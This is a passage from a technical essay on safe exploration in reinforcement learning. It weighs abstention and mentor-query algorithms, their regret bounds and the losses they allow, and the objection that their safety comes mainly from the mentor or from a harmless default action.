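The average regret per round goes to zero if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In a run of a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8. With the distribution above, the agent abstains in roughly 7% of rounds because the inputs are too far away.

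The agent is thus pessimistic about distant inputs but optimistic about nearby ones, and it makes mistakes inside the trusted region. Suppose committing in some bin loses 5 points on average, L is 1, and the rewards have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. With one-dimensional inputs, the agent would typically commit about 5 times before it stops committing in that bin, and with bad luck up to 18 times, for a total loss of 25 to 90 points. It then repeats this process in the next bin, because the algorithm doesn't share information between bins. Liaw and Plaut list this as something to improve.

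The radius also doesn't depend on L. If L were 100, a single commit near the edge of the region could lose almost 1,400 points. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, the way a fatal crash is, because a long enough run can make up for any fixed loss.

Abstaining is therefore enough when doing nothing is always harmless, the existing policy does well on familiar inputs, and its performance worsens only gradually as inputs become less familiar. The designer must also know L and the amount of noise, and be able to tolerate the losses that can occur within the trusted region.

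### Does this only move the problem?

To a large extent, these methods only pass on the safety of the mentor or the default action. Cohen and Hutter's theorem exempts whatever the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues measure risk relative to the mentor, so a bad mentor makes the guarantee empty. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per decision has only about a 0.005% chance of making a million decisions without one. An agent that matches this mentor has almost no regret but will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

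Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. They add that their bounds include rates, so the bounds limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe even with a flawed mentor.

A further reply is that some outside source of safety is unavoidable. No method can solve the Heaven or Hell problem without one, so a fairer comparison is how much each method requires. A safe baseline policy has to exist as a program before training starts, whereas a mentor only has to act well in the situation at hand, without listing the hazards or evaluating the agent's plans. Not having to evaluate plans matters because, as Cohen and Hutter note, a supervisor who watches and intervenes may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if that supervisor would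 never carry it out.

The reply is less convincing for abstention. A car that does nothing on a motorway may cause a crash, and a surgical robot can't always stop halfway through an operation. The designer has to make sure that doing nothing is harmless in unfamiliar situations, which the designer knows least about. Liaw and Plaut suggest that an agent may need to behave safely on its own until help arrives, in which case abstaining has to be harmless only for a limited time.

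The objection is strongest at the start of training, when the agent has few recorded cases and asks the mentor for help at almost every step. Most of the safety at that stage comes from the mentor. The algorithm contributes a rule for when the agent may begin to act alone, and with many dimensions, reaching that point could take longer than any mentor is available.
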